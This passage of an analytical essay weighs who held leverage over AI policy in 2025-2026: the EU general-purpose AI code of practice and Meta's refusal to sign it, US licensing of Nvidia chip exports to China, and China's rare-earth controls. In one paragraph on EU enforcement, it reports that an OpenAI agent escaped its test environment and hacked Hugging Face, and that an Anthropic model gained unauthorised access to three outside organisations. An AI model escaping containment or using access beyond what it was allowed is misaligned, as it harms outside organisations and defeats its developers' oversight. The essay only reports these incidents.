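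Companies objected throughout. In February 2025, according to news reports, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the draft as it stood. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. After the code was published, the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

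The companies got some of what they wanted. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that the companies had "obtained important concessions", but that legislators had secured provisions on copyright and fundamental rights. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the original, though it still worried that the rules would slow down AI in Europe. Both had reasons to say this. Benifei wanted the companies to have no excuse for refusing, and Google had to justify signing a document it had criticised. But both describe a text that moved towards the industry.

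The chance that companies would refuse to sign probably contributed to this, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been embarrassing. But the drafters also needed technical advice from the people who build these models. Comparing drafts can show that the drafters accepted an objection, but not whether they did so because it was right or because they wanted a signature.

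### Who signed

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, and Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three chapters. Mistral did too, although it had asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act weeks earlier. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained publicly that the copyright rules went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the law's copyright and transparency duties. Meta refused the whole code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article.

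The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by 1 August. Eight small organisations, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. No major developer left. The Commission gave no reason on the page. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and a small firm with no model covered by the Act had little to gain by staying once enforcement began. The AI Office may also have removed organisations that didn't develop such models, although its rules let "potential future" developers sign.

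### What refusal costs

The legal duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

| | August 2025 to August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new models | In force | In force |
| Commission's powers | Informal questions and advice | Compulsory requests, model tests, corrective orders, recalls and fines |
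| Benefit of signing | Help from the AI Office and patience with early shortfalls | Checks that focus on the code, and probably smaller fines |
| Cost of refusing | Explaining another method of compliance | The same work, more requests and a greater risk of a fine |

Suppose that following the code would cost a company $50 million more than obeying the law as its own lawyers read it, while proving compliance another way would cost an extra $10 million. Refusing then saves $40 million if nobody can fine the company. After enforcement starts, let F be the fine and d the amount by which refusing raises the chance of getting one. Refusal is still cheaper if

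d × F < $40 million

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so its maximum fine would have been about $4.9 billion. For a fine of that size, refusing to sign saves money only if it raises the chance of the full fine by less than about 0.8 percentage points. The two compliance costs used to calculate this threshold are invented, but when fines are this large, a small increase in risk can have a higher expected cost than years of paperwork.

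The code also had no deadline for signing, so a company that cared only about these costs could have stayed out for the first year and joined in July 2026. Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September. It may have thought that the code would cost it a lot, or that its own approach would satisfy the AI Office, in which case d would be close to zero.

The Commission's need for signatures is harder to estimate. The Act allowed it to write binding common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The large developers could have wrecked the code by jointly refusing to sign, but they might then have faced those binding rules. That risk limited their leverage as a group. Writing the rules was not a very attractive option for the Commission, though, because it would have had to do so late and against American opposition.

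A single company had much less leverage than the group. Suppose the code would have lost its authority if three of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had refused to sign. After Meta refused, two more refusals would have been needed, so each of the other five companies has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the code's survival.

### What Meta's refusal changed

Kaplan announced Meta's decision not to sign on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code. He said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The refusal did not change the text, which the Commission and the member governments then approved.

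Meta's earlier threat may have had more effect. It was public a month before the chairs cut back the safety chapter in the third draft. But other companies were making similar objections, and nobody has shown that the chairs made any particular change for Meta. Even if they did make concessions to get Meta's signature, Meta did not sign.

Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out* (2025) that the Commission had offered one more concession the day before Meta's announcement, letting companies choose which chapters to sign. Meta still refused (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). It could have rejected only the copyright chapter or only the safety chapter, so dislike of one chapter can't fully explain its decision.

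Refusing to sign the code didn't release Meta from any legal duty. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* predicts that regulators and courts will compare companies with the code whether or not they signed it. Meta may therefore have to justify its practices against the code without getting the benefits of signing. It remained free to comply with the Act by a different method, which could be valuable if its lawyers are right that the code requires more than the Act does.

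Other developers don't seem to have followed Meta's example. OpenAI and Mistral had already said they would sign, and Google committed to signing after Meta refused. xAI signed only part of the code, which fits its own complaint about copyright, and the Commission had offered that option before Meta's announcement. As far as the evidence shows, Meta therefore had decisive leverage only over its own signature.

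Meta didn't object to all European codes. In 2026 it signed a separate one on marking AI-generated content, which the European Commission says about 190 organisations had joined by the end of July. Like the general-purpose AI code, the marking code helps companies comply with a binding duty, but it doesn't require them to assess catastrophic risks or adopt a copyright policy for training data.

It's also unclear how much the code changed signatories' conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code was final. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety and security work matched the code. That explanation can't show which of those practices OpenAI would have dropped without the code.

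### The first use of the Commission's powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

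Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Meta did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it had received a request. There is therefore no public evidence yet that Meta has faced the extra scrutiny the Commission said companies could expect if they refused to sign.

The Commission's first investigation to become public concerned two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported it on 14 October. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests,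 according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Signing the code did not protect the companies from compulsory questions, though it may still reduce any fine.

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would normally talk to the company before giving such an order, and could make any promises the company offered binding. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

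A staff shortage could make the Commission's threats less believable. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small office depends on companies to run tests and write up the results, so it needs their cooperation even where it doesn't need them to sign the code. But it can ask for outside help, and by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

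The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may also show how far the law applies to a company's internal work. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing, but the AI Office is asking how the two companies contain the models they are testing. If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep models from the AI Office, at least until one broke into another organization's computers, much as the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its models from Britain's safety institute in *AI 2027*.

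## Licensing power: US decisions on chip exports to China

The US Commerce Department has more power over the companies that design AI chips than the European Commission had over Meta, which could refuse to sign the Commission's code for AI companies. Nvidia, the largest of the chip designers, and its rival AMD can't legally ship their better AI chips to China without a licence from the department. Between 2022 and 2026 the department tightened this control, loosened it and tightened it again. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, is often credited with the loosening. He resigned in November 2026, so we can compare US policy before and after he left.

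### How chip licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that Jeffrey Kessler runs, administers the licences. It measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillion operations the chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

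TPP of an H200 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A company that wants to export a controlled chip submits an application naming the buyer, the quantity and the use. Depending on the review policy, officials either refuse almost every application (a presumption of denial) or consider each one on its merits (case-by-case review). The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, and any of them that disagrees with the Commerce Department can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the president.

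This discretion gives leverage to anyone who can persuade the officials or the president. An exporter seeking a licence may need to persuade only a few people in one administration, whereas changing a law requires persuading Congress. The rules are also easy to change. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual rulemaking procedure, an exemption that Biden's reporting rule for AI companies did not have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) therefore took effect the day it was published, with no public comment beforehand.

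### Ten decisions in four years

| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences become compulsory for the fastest AI chips going to China | Loss |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to slower chips | Loss |
| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion rule" sets up worldwide licensing | Loss |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip needs a licence | Loss |
| May 2025 | Commerce says it won't enforce the diffusion rule | Win |
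| July 2025 | The government promises licences for the H20 | Win |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China | Win, at a price |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share | Win, at a price |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review, with conditions | Partial win |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Loss |

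The 2022 controls covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed its chips' data connection and kept selling them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought these chips under the controls. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), the licence requirement also applied from 17 November 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted to use the chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough to avoid the new limits.

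Biden's diffusion rule, issued in his last days in office, would have sorted countries into tiers, with easy access to chips for close allies, limits for most other countries and a continued block on China. It also controlled the weights of some AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Two days before the deadline, Trump's Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule, but so had other technology companies and several allied governments, so Huang's opposition was probably not necessary to stop it.

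### The H20 and its price

Huang had access to Trump in April 2025 but could not prevent restrictions on the H20. News reports said that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Within days, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*).

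Huang and other technology executives then lobbied Trump to reverse the decision. They argued that the controls hurt American companies in one of the world's largest markets and would push other countries towards Chinese technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, made a similar case in public, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In July, shortly after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

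Huang may have changed Trump's mind, or Trump may have made the concession to help secure a trade deal with China. The US was negotiating with China over rare earths that summer, and Lutnick publicly linked the H20 to those talks. If Trump would have made the concession for the trade deal anyway, Huang was lucky in Barry's sense, meaning that he would have got what he wanted even if he had done nothing.

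In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down. Under the Nash formula, an argument about national interest can lower the price of a licence. Suppose Nvidia makes $50 of profit on every $100 of sales to China and nothing without a licence. If the president thinks the sales neither help nor harm the country, an even split gives the government $25. Suppose Huang then convinces him that the same sales also bring the US $20 of benefit by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The deal is now worth $70, and each side should get $35. Since the government already counts $20 as a benefit, it needs only $15 in cash.

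The profit and benefit in this example are invented. The real share also faced a legal problem, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the 2018 Act bans fees for considering a licence application. For the H200, the government takes its 25 per cent as an import tariff, which it can collect because the chips come from Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing.

### Why the H200 and not Blackwell

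Huang also wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Trump considered raising this with China's leader, Xi Jinping, at their meeting in October 2025. According to news reports, Marco Rubio (secretary of state and national security adviser), the trade representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick all advised against it, and Trump left it out of the talks. Less than six weeks later, on 8 December, he approved sales of the H200 to China. *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) presents the approval as a sign of Huang's growing power and close relationship with the president.

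Huang had similar access on both occasions, but the H200 was an older chip and seems to have met less resistance from Trump's advisers. His influence therefore seems to have depended on what others around the president would accept, as Sacks's did over the 2026 executive order.

The trade truce explains the December decision less well than the July one. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* notes that Trump's reasoning echoed Huang's claim that withholding chips only helps Chinese competitors such as Huawei catch up. It also quotes an analyst who thought Xi cared more about getting chipmaking machines. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, so it wasn't clear that they wanted the H200. Huang clearly wanted to sell it, and he may therefore have had decisive leverage over the approval, although Sacks or AMD might have obtained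 something similar without him.

The January 2026 rule put the decision into regulations and attached conditions. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 that were already on sale in the United States and whose memory speed is under a set limit. The exporter must certify that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and that its total shipments of the product to China won't exceed half its shipments to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Commerce officials judge whether an exporter has met these conditions, so the rule leaves them plenty of discretion.

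### What Congress tried

Many members of Congress wanted tighter controls. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Huang lobbied against it, and negotiators dropped it in early December, days before Trump approved H200 exports to China. The January rule has a similar condition about American customers, so the Act's supporters may still have influenced the terms.

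Republican Michael Lawler's remote-access bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would also cover Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. It had not become law by November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists Senate proposals, all still pending, to let Congress review chip licences, to have Commerce track chips after sale and to press allies to match American controls.

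Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did have one power he could use without passing a law. On 19 November 2026 he used the 2018 Act to publish normally confidential licence records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China.

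### Why approvals are not sales

The records cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about 26 per cent of the chips requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon says all four have ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list of companies with such ties only after BIS had approved their licences.

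Even with a licence, a sale goes ahead only if the exporter meets the conditions, the buyer wants the chips, and the Chinese government lets them in. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the House records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped".

Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in China during its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 11 per cent of the number approved by May. The approvals are good evidence of what BIS was willing to permit, but China gained far less computing power from the policy than they allowed.

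### How Lutnick held up the president's decision

While these licences went through, officials were arguing about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China, though no charges are public. Several officials wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before supplying it.

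The Commerce Department leads the committee that decides which companies are on the list. The other regular members are the State, Defense and Energy departments, and a majority can add a company, so those three could have outvoted Commerce. But Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, found that Commerce had not added any companies in more than a year. They report that when other officials warned Kessler about Megaspeed, he answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen" (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). In practice, Lutnick could stop the committee from adding a company.

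Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, according to *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which draws on interviews with six people. Each time, Lutnick's department failed to carry it out. One official said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change his mind. On 5 November, Bessent, Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went to the Oval Office with Lutnick to settle the matter. Musk supported the other four by phone, while Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but six days later nothing had happened.

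The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick that day, and the sources clearly wanted Lutnick to lose. But Trump partly confirmed their account on 16 November when he said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Trump added that he understood both sides, because relations with China were good.

If the account is right, Lutnick had decisive leverage over the timing, because the controls would have arrived about six months earlier if he had carried out Trump's decision in May. Trump also had decisive leverage, since he could have dismissed Lutnick or set him a deadline. In *AI 2027*, departments carry out the president's decisions, whereas here a cabinet secretary delayed the controls for months after losing the argument in front of the president.

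### The November rule

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports of relationships with an employee and with a former Megaspeed executive. The relationship with the executive mattered for policy because American intelligence officials reportedly suspected the executive of working for China. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on overseas data centres. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim their own rules like this. Bessent and Rubio had apparently bypassed Lutnick by having their own staff write the rule.

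Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre would reach that limit with

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

Companies use many thousands of chips to train the most capable models, so the limit should stop Chinese developers from renting enough in one place, if exporters and data centres obey it. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for some American-owned customers. It formally cancelled most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after Commerce stopped enforcing it.

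The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. This grace period explains why news reports disagree about when the rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a delay of 90 days, while ABC News reported that the rule applied immediately.

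On 17 November, after the rule was released but before it took effect, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's sales forecast no longer included licensed chips for China. Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 there even though it still had approvals. Three days later, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that he saw no need for further limits on older chips.

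### What changed when Huang left

Officials had probably started writing the new rule before Huang resigned, although the timing makes him look decisive, since he left on a Thursday and the rule came out the following Monday. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule ran to 132 pages. Trump had already approved action three times that year, most recently a week before the resignation. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce about Megaspeed since autumn 2025, and the House had passed Lawler's bill in January. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, which some exporters had come to doubt.

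His departure may still have helped to get the rule published. Lutnick had lost an ally, and Nvidia was in no position to lobby. But the effect of the resignation is hard to separate from that of the scandal that caused it. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats were already demanding that Lutnick keep records of his dealings with Huang and Nvidia. Democrats had just won both chambers, so Lutnick could expect an investigation. If Huang had kept his job, Lutnick would have faced much the same pressure, and the rule would probably have come out within weeks anyway.

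The January rule, the policy Huang had lobbied for hardest, stayed in force in the weeks after he left. Bessent, who had fought Lutnick over Megaspeed, was content with it. The two men had disagreed about smuggling and rented chips, but apparently not about licensed sales of the H200. Huang may have been necessary to win the December approval, but once BIS had turned it into a rule, his advocacy was no longer needed to keep it. Trump didn't turn against Huang either. When asked about a campaign to bring him back to Nvidia, Trump said it "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*).

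Huang's exit most plausibly affected Nvidia's own conduct. No published order required Nvidia to stop shipping the H200. Huang had spent years trying to keep the Chinese market, whereas the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing Nvidia's business. If Huang had stayed in charge, Nvidia might have kept using its licences. But Congress would have been investigating him, and Nvidia may also have expected few Chinese orders because Beijing was discouraging them.

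Nvidia, the US government and China each had a veto over H200 sales. Nvidia could refuse to sell, the US government could refuse a licence, and China could stop its companies from buying. China also indirectly influenced the argument inside the White House. Lutnick based his case for delay on how Beijing would react, so some of his apparent leverage over the controls may have been China's.

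## Retaliation: China's rare-earth controls and DeepSeek

Lutnick resisted tighter chip controls because he feared how Beijing would react, and he had reason to. In spring 2025, China's restrictions on rare-earth magnet exports led carmakers in the US and Europe to cut production. These magnets are a chokepoint in the supply chain because buyers need them, can't quickly replace them and can get them only with one government's permission.

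### Why magnets are a chokepoint

Political scientists call this kind of coercion weaponised interdependence. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks concentrate power because businesses seeking efficiency route more and more of their dealings through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off, if it has the domestic institutions to do so. In their account, the US and its allies could cut countries off from the system banks use to message each other, but the US had no similar way to cut them off from the internet.

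Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Magnets make up about 95 per cent of rare-earth consumption by value, and manufacturers use them in cars, weapons, wind turbines and data centres. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets, up from about half in 2005. A new mine in Australia therefore does little to reduce a carmaker's dependence on China if the ore still has to go there for processing.

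Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. He compares China's hold on rare-earth refining with Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, which is above 85 per cent. Rare-earth magnets are also cheap. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts rare earths at less than 1 per cent of a car's value, so China can stop the production of an expensive product while losing very little in sales, which makes its threats more credible.

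But a near monopoly isn't always enough to deter new US controls. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in retaliation for Biden's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, yet Biden issued his diffusion rule a month later. He was about to leave office, and the ban caused no disruption as visible as a closed car factory.

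### From the April controls to the London talks

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs on Chinese goods | Requires licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| May and June 2025 | Restricts chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane | Issues licences slowly |
| June and July 2025 | Lifts those restrictions after talks in London | Speeds up licences |
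| September and October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Announces much wider controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the wider controls for a year |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027, but tightens chip controls | Extends its suspension to the same date |

China introduced the first controls on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The controls covered seven rare earths and their magnets, and exports of both fell sharply in April and May. Evli's *Mutually assured recession* reports that Ford had to close its Chicago plant that May.

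In Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to reduce their tariffs. The American tariff on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and was stopping most trade between the two countries, so the magnet shortage was only one reason for the agreement. The US then accused China of holding back licences and imposed the May restrictions. In London on 9 and 10 June, negotiators agreed to undo both sides' recent moves. Farrell, in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, quotes a June speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" in rare earths and put the US in a "crunch".

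As far as the published terms show, the London deal gave China back only what the US had taken away a few weeks earlier. The older controls on AI chips, including the one on Nvidia's H20, stayed in force.

### Magnets or lobbying?

Five weeks after the London trade talks, the US government promised Nvidia licences to sell its H20 chip to China. The two main explanations are that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to allow the sales, and that Trump allowed them in exchange for rare-earth magnets from China.

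Officials themselves supported the second explanation. On 15 July, a day after Nvidia announced the promise, Lutnick said the government had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets". Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that the US had used in Geneva and London. Later that month, the press reported that Commerce officials had instructions to avoid tough new controls on China during the trade talks.

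But in June, Bessent had told senators that there was no "quid pro quo" of chips for rare earths, and another White House adviser had ruled out relaxing controls on exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. Chinese customs figures also show that magnet exports to the US rose more than sevenfold between May and June, before anyone promised Nvidia a licence. China's commerce ministry said that the US had acted on its own initiative. Each of these statements suited the person making it. In July, Lutnick and Bessent had to defend the sales to critics in Congress, and a trade for magnets was easier to defend than a concession to a chipmaker. Beijing did not want to admit that it had used magnets to get chips.

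The timing of the decision fits Huang's lobbying better than a promise to Beijing, since Huang met Trump on 10 July, four days before Nvidia's announcement. The 15 per cent charge that Trump negotiated with Huang in August also looks odd if he was charging Nvidia for licences he had already promised Beijing.

Huang's lobbying had failed in April, though, before the factories stopped. The London talks had also ended without a reversal on the H20, even though the US badly needed magnets. The reversal came only when Trump was under pressure from both Huang and Beijing. This suggests that each was necessary in July, which would give both decisive leverage over the same decision. The evidence is weak, because other things also changed between April and July, including how much influence the officials who wanted strict controls had. If either cause would have been enough by July, each has a degree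 of responsibility of 1/2.

### The October controls and the Busan truce

On 30 September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the new rule covered any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If two listed companies each owned 25 per cent of a chip distributor, the distributor would face the same licence requirements as they did.

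China answered on 9 October with controls on five more rare earths and on the equipment for processing them. It also planned to require licences for foreign-made parts that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. A German company selling a motor to an American one could have needed permission from Beijing. These controls were closer to weaponised interdependence than the April ones because China was now claiming authority over trade between other countries. Farrell and Newman treat a country's dependence on one foreign supplier as a separate and older kind of power. Beijing also said it would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for developing AI with potential military uses, which was the first time the controls had mentioned AI directly.

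The IEA estimates that the full controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, with potential direct losses of more than $1.5 trillion in the US. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licensing system. The US cut some tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November, less than six weeks after publishing it.

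China probably had decisive leverage over that suspension. A White House fact sheet described it as part of the deal with China, according to Paul Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*, and nobody has suggested another reason why the US would drop a new rule so quickly. The US also gave up little compared with what it risked losing. By the rule p > c/L, even if officials valued the Affiliates Rule at $15 billion a year, any chance above 1 per cent of losing $1.5 trillion would have justified giving it up. (The IEA's figure assumes that China enforces its controls fully, so the real threshold was higher, but it would still be low.) BIS expected the suspension to save exporters only 245 licence applications, though that number is a poor guide to what blacklisted companies could buy through their subsidiaries.

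The US may have written the rule to trade it away. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* suggests that the rule may remain a bargaining tool, since it returns automatically unless the US extends the suspension. If that was the plan, it went badly, because the rule provoked a threat that far outweighed its value in the negotiations. The suspension also went further than China needed. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* notes that it applied to listed companies from every country.

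China got the US to suspend an export rule by restricting rare-earth exports, whereas in *AI 2027* it has no way short of a war over Taiwan to make the US change course.

### What became of the truce

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In May they agreed on a framework for "strategic stability", and China pledged to buy Boeing aircraft. At their September summit in Washington they extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that the two sides also proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods, but had not finalised them by November. According to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*, the September summit made no progress on China's mineral restrictions.

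The truce continued past its one-year term. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October controls (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The US also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule (DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026)).

The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, settled very little. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing's statement left out the truce, rare earths and chip controls, and that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. A former Chinese official told AsiaOne that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step", because what it withholds gives it leverage later. Two weeks earlier, American officials had told China to deliver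 the promised rare earths immediately (AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026)).

The US rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting and seriously tested China's leverage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Yet on 24 November the ministry extended the expiring pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban. The Straits Times points out that China could have retaliated just by letting the pause lapse. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January.

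China therefore didn't have decisive leverage over whether the US issued the rule, although fear of its reaction may have helped Lutnick delay it for six months. American officials may take the next warning less seriously because they saw no immediate retaliation. But Xi had other reasons to wait before retaliating. He faces a party congress in 2027, and Nvidia had just brought Huang back as chief executive after lobbying by Trump. A former CIA official called Huang's return a "huge victory" for China.

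### Beijing's power to refuse

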